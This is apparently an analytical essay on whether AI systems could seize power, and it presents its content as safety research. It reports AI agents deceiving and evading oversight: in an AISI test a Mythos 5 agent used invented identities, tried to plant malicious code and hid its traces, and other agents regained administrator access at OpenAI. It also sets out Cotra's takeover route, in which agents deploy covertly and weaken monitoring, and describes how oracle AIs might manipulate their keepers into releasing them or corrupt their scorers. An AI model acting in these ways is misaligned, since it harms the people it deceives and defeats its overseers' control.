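Later that month, an AI agent tried to deceive people as well as computers. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, covers 122 runs of an AISI test in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organizations that they had chosen themselves. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took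 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under another name. It also sent files to people, hoping they would run them, but one member of the public became suspicious and opened the code in a secure environment.

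AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no evidence that the activity caused real-world harm, but it warned that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on people being vigilant. It can't say how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

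One refusal is weak evidence of how often such attempts would succeed. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent, an AI that made 300 of them would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The true figure would probably be lower, since maintainers warn one another and websites delete fake accounts. But an AI that is bad at persuasion could still be persuasive enough for a cyberattack, because a hacker may need to fool only one person once, while a politician has to keep the trust of many people for years.

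### Simulated networks

AISI's simulated networks, or cyber ranges, measure technical skill more systematically than a few incidents can. The best known is The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. The table adds results from AISI's later tests and from its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December.

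| Range | What it simulates | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 in April, 6 of 10 for a newer version; GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | A network with industrial control systems | Claude Mythos Preview: none in April, 3 of 10 for the newer version |
| Zero Energy | A better-protected research company | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra: every completed run; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

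Small differences in reliability at each step greatly change how often an agent finishes, as with Barak and Edelman's long tasks. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, an agent that finished 3 times in 10 would succeed at each step about 96.3% of the time, and one that finished 6 times in 10 would succeed at each step about 98.4% of the time.

Zero Energy is harder because AISI didn't plant a route for the attacker to find. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median run of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen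 models do on its earlier ranges.

The test was easier than a real attack because AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization, or that it could evade a capable security team.

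These ranges had no defenders, so success on them shows that an AI can carry out a long technical plan, but not that it can outwit an opponent. Hugging Face did have defenders, and they shut the agents out within days.

### From a breach to a takeover

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, thinks the breach came closer to a takeover than its outcome suggests. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she compares the breach with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, when single agents tampered with their own tests. Compared with that, she writes, the breach "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

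In her scenario, the takeover starts inside the AI company. Agents would first establish a covert deployment, continuing to run on the company's computers without its knowledge. She thinks frontier agents will probably be capable of this within six months. The agents could then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer, more capable models. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the group might gain control of the company and the development of future systems. Governments and armed forces might by then depend on those systems, and the group could seize power by force.

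A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum listed ways an AI might take over, from biological weapons to a robot coup, and thought most would be unavailable in the next six months. Another reader replied that Cotra's six months seemed to apply only to the covert deployment. She gives no date for the later steps, and her 50% is an impression, not a calculation.

Cotra's route requires little political skill, because the company hands over its work for its own reasons, but it does require strategic skill. The agents would have to hide for a long time from people looking for them, and choose when to act. In July they launched a noisy attack that the victim noticed within days. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained false records of what an agent had done, but the examples METR found were small tests, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the scorer. Cotra believes they could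 easily have been more secretive if they had been trying to fool people. She may be right, but the incident can't show how well they would have done.

The agents achieved some persistence without a long-term plan. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to part of OpenAI's infrastructure. At AISI, later agents similarly reused accounts that an earlier one had set up. A group of agents could keep a foothold for longer than any single agent lasted. But OpenAI still controlled the computers the agents ran on, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the internal model that drove the attack.

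### Whether hacking alone could cause a catastrophe

An attack on power, water or hospitals might do terrible harm even if the attacker had no idea what to do next, because a catastrophe, unlike a takeover, doesn't have to last. AI-assisted attacks have already disrupted public services. Engadget reports that some online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after one. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions others against the Canadian government and the European Commission. The results on Cooling Tower suggest that AI can also attack networks that include industrial equipment, at least when they are small and undefended.

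These attacks are far from catastrophic, and one difference is how long they would have to last. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues counted losses of more than $100 billion as catastrophic. An attack that cost $5 billion a day would take 20 days to reach that figure. Engineers would be working to restore service throughout, so the attacker would probably have to anticipate and respond to their repairs, which takes strategic skill. Hacking alone might be enough if the first attack did widespread damage that took months to repair. That is possible in principle, but neither AISI's tests nor the incidents of 2025 and 2026 show that an AI could do it.

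People's reactions could also turn a limited attack into a larger disaster. When Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, it didn't know which model had attacked it until OpenAI told it four days later. If agents had instead shut down part of a country's power grid during an international crisis, its government might have blamed a rival state and retaliated before anyone found the real cause. The AI wouldn't have needed any strategic or political skill, because people would have made the decision to retaliate.

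## Experiments on persuasion, negotiation, forecasting and running a shop

The agents in those incidents were much better at breaking into networks than at persuading people. One of them pressured a software maintainer to accept its code, and the maintainer refused. But the agents were taking hacking tests, so their poor persuasion is weak evidence of how good AI could be at politics. Researchers have also tested several of the supposedly missing skills directly, and AI now matches or beats experts at some of them.

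### Persuasion in a single conversation

The clearest results are in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader, then rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

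The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a leading international contest. Four were world champions. The debaters chose the positions by vote, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After losing to the AI, 43 of them came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

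| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift in agreement, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI models shifted people's views by about 13 points. Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of humans. Coaching didn't improve the debaters by a statistically significant amount.

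In the fourth experiment, participants had a conversation about Save the Children and could then donate any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for it. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence, more than three times as much.

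The AI's advantage came largely from how much it could say. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims a persuader made predicted their persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were very bad at noticing false claims.

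This makes the result less like the popular image of a machine that finds the perfect words for each listener. Still, the slowed-down AI tied with some of the world's best debaters, and a real campaign would have no reason to slow it down.

Most of the effect wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants from the first three experiments, most of them about ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

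### From a conversation to a following

Persuading someone in a conversation is only part of what a politician has to do. In these experiments, the researchers paid people to take part, and each participant heard from one persuader, with nobody arguing the other side. Voters in an election also hear from rival candidates, newspapers and sceptical friends. Participants could give up at most £1, whereas members of a political movement may give up their evenings or their jobs, and those who join a coup may risk prison.

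Another difference is trust. The persuaders and participants were strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI may have no advantage over someone the listener already knows. They also didn't test experienced negotiators or politicians. A leader's supporters often stay because they know one another and would lose friends by leaving. A 14-minute conversation with a stranger can't test whether an AI could create that kind of loyalty.

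The effect fades, but this is probably less of an obstacle for an AI than for a human campaign. A fall from 12.9 points to 1.9 over ten months is equivalent to halving about every three and a half months. If the decline were steady and later conversations worked as well as the first, an AI would need to speak to each person a few times a year to maintain much of its influence. That would exhaust a team of canvassers, but an AI could do it cheaply. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would keep the effect going or people would start to ignore them.

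Organized opponents could also use the same models, and if two campaigns with equally persuasive AI reached the same voters, much of the advantage might cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could then go to the companies that supply the AI, since they can decide which positions their models argue for. People could gain power this way whether or not any AI wanted it.

### Whether slightly superhuman persuasion would be enough

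The LessWrong essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI might not need a mass following if it could win over a few people who already had power. The author's friend had argued in a debate that society was much harder to hack than software, because people notice strange events, adapt and push back. The author replied that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon had all taken over countries despite this resistance, so an AI could choose ambitious people and help them do the same.

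Such people need luck as well as skill. Lenin failed for years before war gave him an opportunity. But the author argues that an AI could also wait, and could support many candidates at once, putting more effort into those who made progress. The most obvious targets would be the heads of AI companies. They already tend to expect AI to turn out well, and people are biased in favor of things they helped to create. An AI that controlled one of these companies through its chief executive could slip spyware into code that runs almost everywhere and talk to almost a billion users.

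The historical examples show that a person can seize a country, but they are a biased sample because most people with that ambition fail. The author accepts this and relies on the number of attempts to make up for it, but more attempts also mean more chances of exposure. Suppose an AI cultivates 20 people, each with a 2% chance of gaining great power and a 5% chance of reporting the AI first. If the cases are independent, there is about a 33% chance that at least one person succeeds and a 64% chance that at least one reports the AI. The strategy works only if the reports don't matter much or the AI is good at judging whom to approach, a political skill that the persuasion experiments didn't test.

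The essay argues that people are easy to manipulate, citing users who have damaged their own lives after becoming convinced that a chatbot had revealed something momentous to them. The author admits that these people are probably more prone to mental illness than average, but expects smarter models to affect more people. The experiments give this argument some support. AI's lead over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0), so well-informed people aren't immune. But a chief executive has lawyers, a board and colleagues who would question why the company was suddenly following a chatbot's instructions.

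One reader of the essay thought, much as Lee did about strategy, that superhuman persuasion might arrive long after superhuman mathematics, because evolution had been improving humans' persuasive ability for a very long time. The results of Hackenburg and colleagues count against this view, at least for arguments conducted by text. Another reader observed that Charles Manson built his cult with drugs and power games rather than arguments. An AI using the same words as a frightening man may not have the same effect.

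Another reader suggested that the AI might not have to be especially clever. If several talented people became attached to a likeable AI, it could introduce them and help them trust one another, and they would do the planning. But the same reader noted that the young engineers and security experts who would be most useful seem unusually resistant to falling for chatbots.

Someone also asked what an AI with superhuman persuasion would do with power if it still depended on humans to keep civilization running. Another reader suggested that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up the deployment of robots that could replace people, and only then take over. The AI would have to keep up the deception until the robots were built, and the evidence that AI can change a stranger's mind for a few months doesn't show that it could.

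### Cicero and the simulated nuclear crises

Negotiation is harder to test than persuasion because the other side wants something too. Researchers have long favored the board game Diplomacy as a test. Seven players make private deals, form alliances and then move at the same time, so anyone can break a promise without warning. In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning system that predicted what the other players would do. It played 40 games against people in an anonymous online league, scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

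Four years ago, the AI Cicero could make and use alliances with humans in the game Diplomacy. But it had learned from records of many earlier games, and it couldn't have negotiated a trade treaty. Diplomacy also has fixed rules and a definite end, which fits Patel's view that such games give a misleading picture of power.

General-purpose language models can now play games of conflict without specialized training. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent couldn't tell that the change was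 accidental. The models played 21 games without human players, including one game for each model against a copy of itself.

Claude won eight of its twelve games against the other two models, GPT-5.2 won six and Gemini won four. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, which made it look reliable. Once the crisis became serious, it often went further than it had announced, and its opponents failed to adjust even though they had a record of its earlier moves. Payne regards this as sophisticated deception. But he asked the models for a public signal and a private action and told them that the two could differ, so the result is better evidence that they can deceive than that they would do so unprompted.

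GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. It lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, mostly because they took advantage of its restraint, but won six of eight when there was one. In one game it held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear campaign at the last moment, and an accident turned the campaign into all-out war. Gemini had noticed that GPT-5.2's actions often didn't match its announcements, and it predicted an all-out conventional effort on that turn. In another game, Gemini noted that its opponent's empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but it still predicted only another threat.

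It's not clear how much of this was strategy. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 deliberately built a reputation for restraint in order to exploit it. GPT-5.2 also played only twelve games, four of them without a deadline, and all six of its wins came in games with one. If the wins had fallen at random among the twelve games, the chance of this would be about 3%. That is low enough to take the pattern seriously, but the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline might not be the cause.

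The models' most obvious weakness was their failure to compromise. No model in any game chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. Their nuclear threats were also weak, making opponents back down only 25% of the time. A leader who never concedes will struggle to hold a coalition together, although a game that one side must win may discourage concessions in a way that ordinary politics doesn't.

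Because no humans played, these games can't show whether the models are better or worse at strategy than people. Payne mentions one earlier comparison, from 2024, in which Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, but the study compared behavior rather than skill, and the models are now old. The leaders in Payne's games also had only one opponent to think about. They didn't have to persuade a parliament to pay for the war or worry that their own generals might refuse to launch the missiles.

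### Forecasting against experts

Good strategy depends on anticipating events, and Barak and Edelman expected extra intelligence to help little with this over long periods. Forecasting tournaments test prediction over shorter periods. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a seasonal cup where entrants estimate the probabilities of events in politics, economics and other fields. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The winning system's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the system.

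AI forecasting had improved quickly. One of Metaculus' own bots came 37th out of 551 entrants in summer 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of the site's analyses. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that a more specialized system from the company Preseen reached third place in spring 2026.

The best human forecasters don't necessarily enter the cup, so winning it doesn't make an AI the best forecaster in the world. Several comparisons with recognized experts have had conflicting results. One of them, ForecastBench, is a continuing test that compares AI with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the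 superforecasters. The superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how well they would have done on newer questions. It acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable with time.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that those superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their predictions, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise often. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is reasonable. *Not So Fast* also criticizes the use of questions from prediction markets, because the AI systems can see the market's current price. The forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had matched that price almost perfectly.

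An AI that copies a good forecast hasn't shown much skill of its own. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked whether any forecaster had improved on the market prices in ForecastBench. As of 11 August, none clearly had, once the results were corrected for the large number of forecasters tested. The leading AI system and the superforecasters' median prediction came closest. The AI may therefore be as good as the superforecasters on these questions, but the superforecasters didn't clearly beat the market either.

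In Metaculus' own comparisons, its professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots by a large margin in all four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and the margin was wider at the end than at the start. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) reports that the professionals were still ahead in the January to April tournament. On the available evidence, the best AI forecasters are about level with very good humans but may still be behind the best human teams.

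AI forecasts would matter even if they were only as accurate as human ones, because they are much cheaper and faster. A prediction from a group of human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes, so a single copy running nonstop could assess about a thousand possible plans in a week. Much of AI forecasters' accuracy also seems to come from thoroughness. The forecaster who writes Telling the Future, and who works with Preseen, says Preseen's AI read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another.

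This fits the persuasion experiments, where the AI did well by quickly supplying a great deal of information. Barak and Edelman seem to have underestimated how far skill at processing information would carry over to tasks that involve judgment.

However, their argument was mainly about long-term plans, and the cup covers only about four months. Some older evidence from human forecasters suggests that skill helps over longer periods than that. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters were as good at telling which events would happen 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were at 60 days. That fivefold difference is large, especially since both groups were human. But 300 days is short compared with a political career, and a forecaster at the AI company Mantic thinks that humans keep an edge over periods of years, which can't be tested yet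 because competent AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough.

Most tournament questions are about whether something will happen, but a strategist also needs to predict what will happen if they do one thing rather than another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Researchers at the institute thought the systems had since improved but were still worse than top superforecasters.

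Even a correct conditional forecast may not show cause and effect. Suppose an economy tends to do badly after the opposition wins an election. The opposition's policies might be harmful, or voters might have thrown out the government because the economy was already failing. To separate such possibilities, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see how the rest of the game turns out. Politicians can't replay real decisions this way, and an AI that practiced on Freeciv would still have to learn whether real people behave like the ones in the game.

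An AI planning a takeover would also need to predict how quickly rival AI systems would improve, and both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

### Running a shop

Running a shop combines these skills over a longer period. A shopkeeper has to predict demand, bargain with suppliers, refuse bad deals and remember what happened last week. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had AI agents manage a simulated vending machine. The individual tasks were easy, so the experiment mainly tested whether an agent could keep behaving sensibly for a long time.

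Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed the machine well in its best run. In its shortest run, it found that it couldn't stock the machine and looked for a support team that didn't exist. It then wrote to imaginary executives about an impending collapse and announced that it had closed the business. The simulation had no way to close the business and kept charging fees, so the agent sent an emergency complaint about unauthorized charges. A person might also have misunderstood the stocking problem, but most people would have checked the machine before trying to close the business.

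Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, tried the same idea with real customers in 2025. In Project Vend, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month and lost money. It ignored an offer of $100 for drinks that it could have bought for about $15, and it sold metal cubes for less than it paid for them. Staff, who made up nearly all of its customers, talked it into giving them discounts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with newer models and better tools, the shop mostly stopped losing money, but people could still talk the models into bad deals.

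That weakness, together with the persuasion results, suggests that an AI can be good at changing other people's minds but bad at holding its own position, although the two experiments used different models and can't be compared directly. Companies train their models to be helpful, which is a handicap when a customer wants something for free. A model that sought power for itself might be less generous, or it might have the same habits, which its opponents could exploit.

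More recent agents still struggle with larger businesses. *AutoVend* (October 2026) tests whether an agent can manage a network of vending machines that share a warehouse. Goods earn nothing while they sit in the warehouse, but each restocking trip costs money, so the agent has to decide which products to send to which machines and when a trip is worth it. Four of the five language-model agents did worse than a program that managed its stock by fixed rules.

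This result is poor, but it has limited bearing on whether an AI could take over. Keeping machines stocked is closer to logistics than to politics, and an agent that can write software could in principle write the rule-based program to make the decisions. The failure in Vending-Bench, where the agent misread its situation and acted on the mistake for the rest of the run, would be more worrying in an AI trying to rule. Neither test involves employees who might resign or investors who might replace the manager, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that an AI could run a large company, let alone a government.

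| Skill | Best evidence | Level against humans | What the evidence leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading a stranger | The four experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues | Better than elite debaters and professional canvassers, by text | High stakes, spoken conversation and someone arguing the other side |
| Building a following | No direct test | Unknown | Whether supporters would stay loyal for years against organized opposition |
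| Negotiating | Cicero's 40 games of Diplomacy | Top 10% of players in an online league | Real interests at stake, and players who can change the rules |
| Handling a crisis | The 21 simulated games run by Payne | Unknown, since no humans played | Allies, public opinion and subordinates who might disobey |
| Forecasting | The Metaculus Cup, ForecastBench and contests with professionals | About level with very good forecasters, perhaps behind the best teams | Periods of years, and the effects of the forecaster's own actions |
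| Running a business | *AutoVend* and Project Vend | Four of five agents did worse than a rule-based program; no clear human comparison | Managing people, and competing for years with other firms |

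## Oracle AI: proposals for systems that only answer questions

AI can already out-argue elite debaters by text and forecast about as well as very good humans, so it would be unwise to count on it staying bad at politics. An older proposal, which doesn't rely on that weakness, is to restrict what an AI can do with its knowledge, even if it comes to know more than people do about every subject. *Oracle AI*, an entry in LessWrong's online encyclopedia, credits Nick Bostrom with the name "oracle" for a system that only answers questions.

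Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote the main early analysis, *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They saw no strong reason to think AI would stop at human level, and giving a very powerful system the right goals had proved harder than expected. An oracle looked like a way to get some of such a system's benefits without solving that problem first. Its owners could keep it on an isolated computer, without access to robots or a bank account, so that it could affect the world only through the people who read its answers. Those people could check an answer or ignore it.

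The three authors concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. A knowledgeable oracle might get its controllers to give it more power by pretending to be benevolent, or by bribing or blackmailing them. It might also give answers that subtly changed the world until somebody released it. In informal experiments, one person played the oracle and tried to persuade another to let it out, and succeeded surprisingly often. But the players knew they were in a game, so the results are weak evidence of what a real supervisor would do.

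Bostrom returned to oracles in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, he compared them with "genies", which carry out one high-level command and then wait for the next, and "sovereigns", which pursue long-range goals on their own. He thought a genie seemed more dangerous than an oracle, and that if its owners had to confine it to make it safe, they might do better to ask it for blueprints and build what they wanted themselves.

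He also thought that an oracle could be useful even if nobody trusted it, because some answers are hard to find but easy to check. If an oracle claims to have found the two prime factors of a 600-digit number, anyone with a computer can multiply them to check, but there is no such test for a plan to reform the health service.

Bostrom also lists problems other than escape. As an oracle learned more about the world, its understanding of an instruction such as "stay inside the box" might change. It might steer its users towards easy questions. It might also give answers that made the world simpler and therefore easier to predict. For example, an oracle rewarded for forecasting unemployment accurately would do very well in an economy where nobody changed jobs.

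Bostrom thought the three types could ultimately achieve much the same things, since people could use any of them to imitate the others. For example, a person could ask an oracle how to build a sovereign and then follow the instructions.

### An oracle that understands politics

An oracle only answers questions, but those questions may cover one subject or many. A pocket calculator is an oracle for arithmetic, and Bostrom counts it as a superintelligent one. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) calls such systems domain-specific oracles. Unlike a calculator, a general oracle may have political skill, because it must understand politics to give good political advice.

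Suppose a prime minister asks whether to call an early election. To answer well, the oracle has to predict how voters, rival parties and the prime minister's own colleagues will respond, and how each will react to the others. Predicting people and planning around them are two abilities that benwr treats as signs of a strategically superhuman agent. An oracle that can do this well has many of the dangerous skills, and lacks only the authority and the means to use them on its own.

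That gap between knowing and doing is wide in surgery, which takes steady hands as well as knowledge. It is narrower in politics, because politicians do much of their work with words, which an oracle can also produce. The AI systems that beat the debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' study only wrote text to one person, so an oracle that can hold a conversation has the same means of persuasion.

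Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objected to a different part of the proposal, the common assumption that an oracle wouldn't need goals because it "just" answers questions. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, he argued that it would need at least the goal of answering, which would lead to further goals, such as acquiring information and improving its own code. Telling a friend the time doesn't feel like pursuing a goal, but the answer depends on a brain that evolution shaped and a watch that somebody had to buy.

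He is right that finding a good answer requires a powerful search, but it's less clear that the search has to consider anything outside the problem. A chess engine, for example, searches millions of positions without considering anything outside the game. How dangerous an oracle is depends largely on whether its search includes the person who will read the answer.

One participant in *Superintelligence 16*, a reading group discussion, proposed an "Ivory Tower AI". A user would ask it what some other agent could do to achieve a particular aim. The AI would plan as if it controlled that agent's decisions, without considering how its own advice would affect anyone. It would still understand politics, but it would have no reason to use that understanding to influence its users.

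### An oracle that answers as if nobody will read it

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, turned this idea into a precise design. They assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, acts only to maximize its reward, and could give at least one answer that would eventually lead to its release and bring the highest possible reward. Such an oracle would always give an answer that leads to its release.

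Its operators could switch it off after each answer, before anyone reads what it wrote. It would then gain nothing by manipulating readers, but it would also gain nothing by being right. Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution is to reward it occasionally. With some small probability, an "erasure" happens. Nobody ever sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the real outcome and scores the answer against it. The rest of the time, the oracle gets zero and the operators shut it down, and only then do people read the answer. They call this a counterfactual oracle, and its reward is

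R = I_E × S(F, o)

Here F is the quantity being predicted, such as a share price in three months, and o is the oracle's answer. I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, so the oracle maximizes its expected score by reporting its honest expectation of F. One such rule is −(F − o)². Its expected value is −Var(F) − (E(F) − o)², and the oracle controls only the second term, which is largest when o = E(F). Because the score counts only after an erasure, the oracle reports E(F | E), the value it expects F to have if nobody ever reads the answer.

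Suppose the operators ask for the price of a tonne of wheat in three months, and there is a 1% chance of erasure. A forecast scores 100 points minus the square of its error in dollars. The oracle correctly predicts that the price will be $200 if its forecast has no influence, and that a forecast of $230, if people read it, would cause panic buying and push the price to exactly $230.

A forecaster whose published predictions always counted would get full marks for saying $230. The counterfactual oracle would not:

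- For an answer of $200, the expected reward is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0 = 1.
- For an answer of $230, it is 0.01 × (100 − 30²) + 0.99 × 0 = −8.

An answer that talked a reader into releasing the oracle would earn no more reward, because it would be read only in the 99% of cases where the reward is fixed at zero. Raising the chance of erasure to 10% would multiply both figures by ten, and the honest answer would still score higher. A low chance slows training, though, because at 1% the oracle gets feedback on only one question in a hundred.

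Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a very small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw a prediction, the companies made between 0 and 25 in profit. Publishing a prediction changed the profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. The network's error fell to zero on erased predictions but not on published ones. For example, if it correctly predicted that a company would make 6 with no prediction published, publishing the 6 raised the profit to 7.8.

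An ordinary forecaster could have predicted this company's profit exactly by publishing 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That forecast would have raised the profit by three-quarters. The counterfactual oracle has no reason to change the world its readers live in, but as a result it predicts that world less accurately.

### What the counterfactual oracle assumes

The safety argument assumes that the oracle can't corrupt the automatic scorer. That can't be taken for granted, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how a scorer worked. An answer could exploit a flaw in the scorer's software if the scorer accepts long passages of text or code, but there is little opportunity for this if it accepts only a number.

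The argument also assumes that the oracle pursues the reward its designers wrote down. A participant in *Superintelligence 16* pointed to research on how training can produce a system whose goals differ from the ones it was trained on. Such a system might forecast accurately because it had learned that good forecasts keep it in use, but still slip something else into an answer that people would read, and the equation wouldn't rule this out.

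Even if both assumptions hold, the design works only for questions that people can settle without seeing the oracle's answer. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, an oracle asked whether a medical treatment will work has a reason to answer well only if doctors test the treatment even when the answer is erased. The operators also can't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first might expect this and base its answer on a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

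This makes political advice awkward. A candidate can ask how many votes her party will win if nobody reads the forecast, but she can't simply ask which of two speeches would win her more votes, because after an erasure she wouldn't know which one the oracle had picked. She could ask for a forecast for each speech and promise to choose between them by coin toss if an erasure happened. The oracle would then have a reason to forecast both honestly, but about once in every hundred questions she would have to leave the choice of speech to chance.

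Counterfactual oracles are better suited to giving warnings. People who ask about future risks hope to make the prediction wrong by acting on it. A forecaster that is penalized when people prevent the disaster it predicted has a reason to withhold its warning. A counterfactual oracle doesn't, because it predicts what will happen if nobody hears the warning. But when its answer is erased, the users lose the warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) offers a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the oracle uses for planning, so users never lose a real answer.

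### An oracle with a short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design lets people read every answer but limits the oracle to a small list of permitted answers. The operators write the list and leave out anything that might lead to the oracle's release. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no".

A choice from a list of size |L| conveys log₂|L| bits of information, so a list of 1,024 answers allows 10 bits, the same as ten yes-or-no answers. Ordinary text takes about 8 bits per character, so an oracle limited to 10 bits couldn't spell a two-letter word of its own choosing. Much of the AI's advantage in the persuasion experiments came from how much it could write, and an oracle with 10 bits can't write out an argument.

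The reward depends on what happens after the answer. If the operators ask which of several shares will do best next week, they can use

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where r(o) is the chosen share's final rank. With five companies on the list, the best share earns the oracle 1, the second best 0.75 and the worst 0.

Operators can also ask questions whose answers they can't score with a formula. To find out which research project to fund, they can fund the oracle's choice and a randomly chosen project, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice seemed. An oracle that knew its operators well could predict what they would probably value.

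Unlike the counterfactual oracle, this one can gain by making its own prediction come true. If investors trust it, naming an obscure company may be enough to send that company's shares to the top of the list. The design is safest when the best answer stays the best after the oracle announces it, a condition Armstrong and O'Rourke call "top answer preserving".

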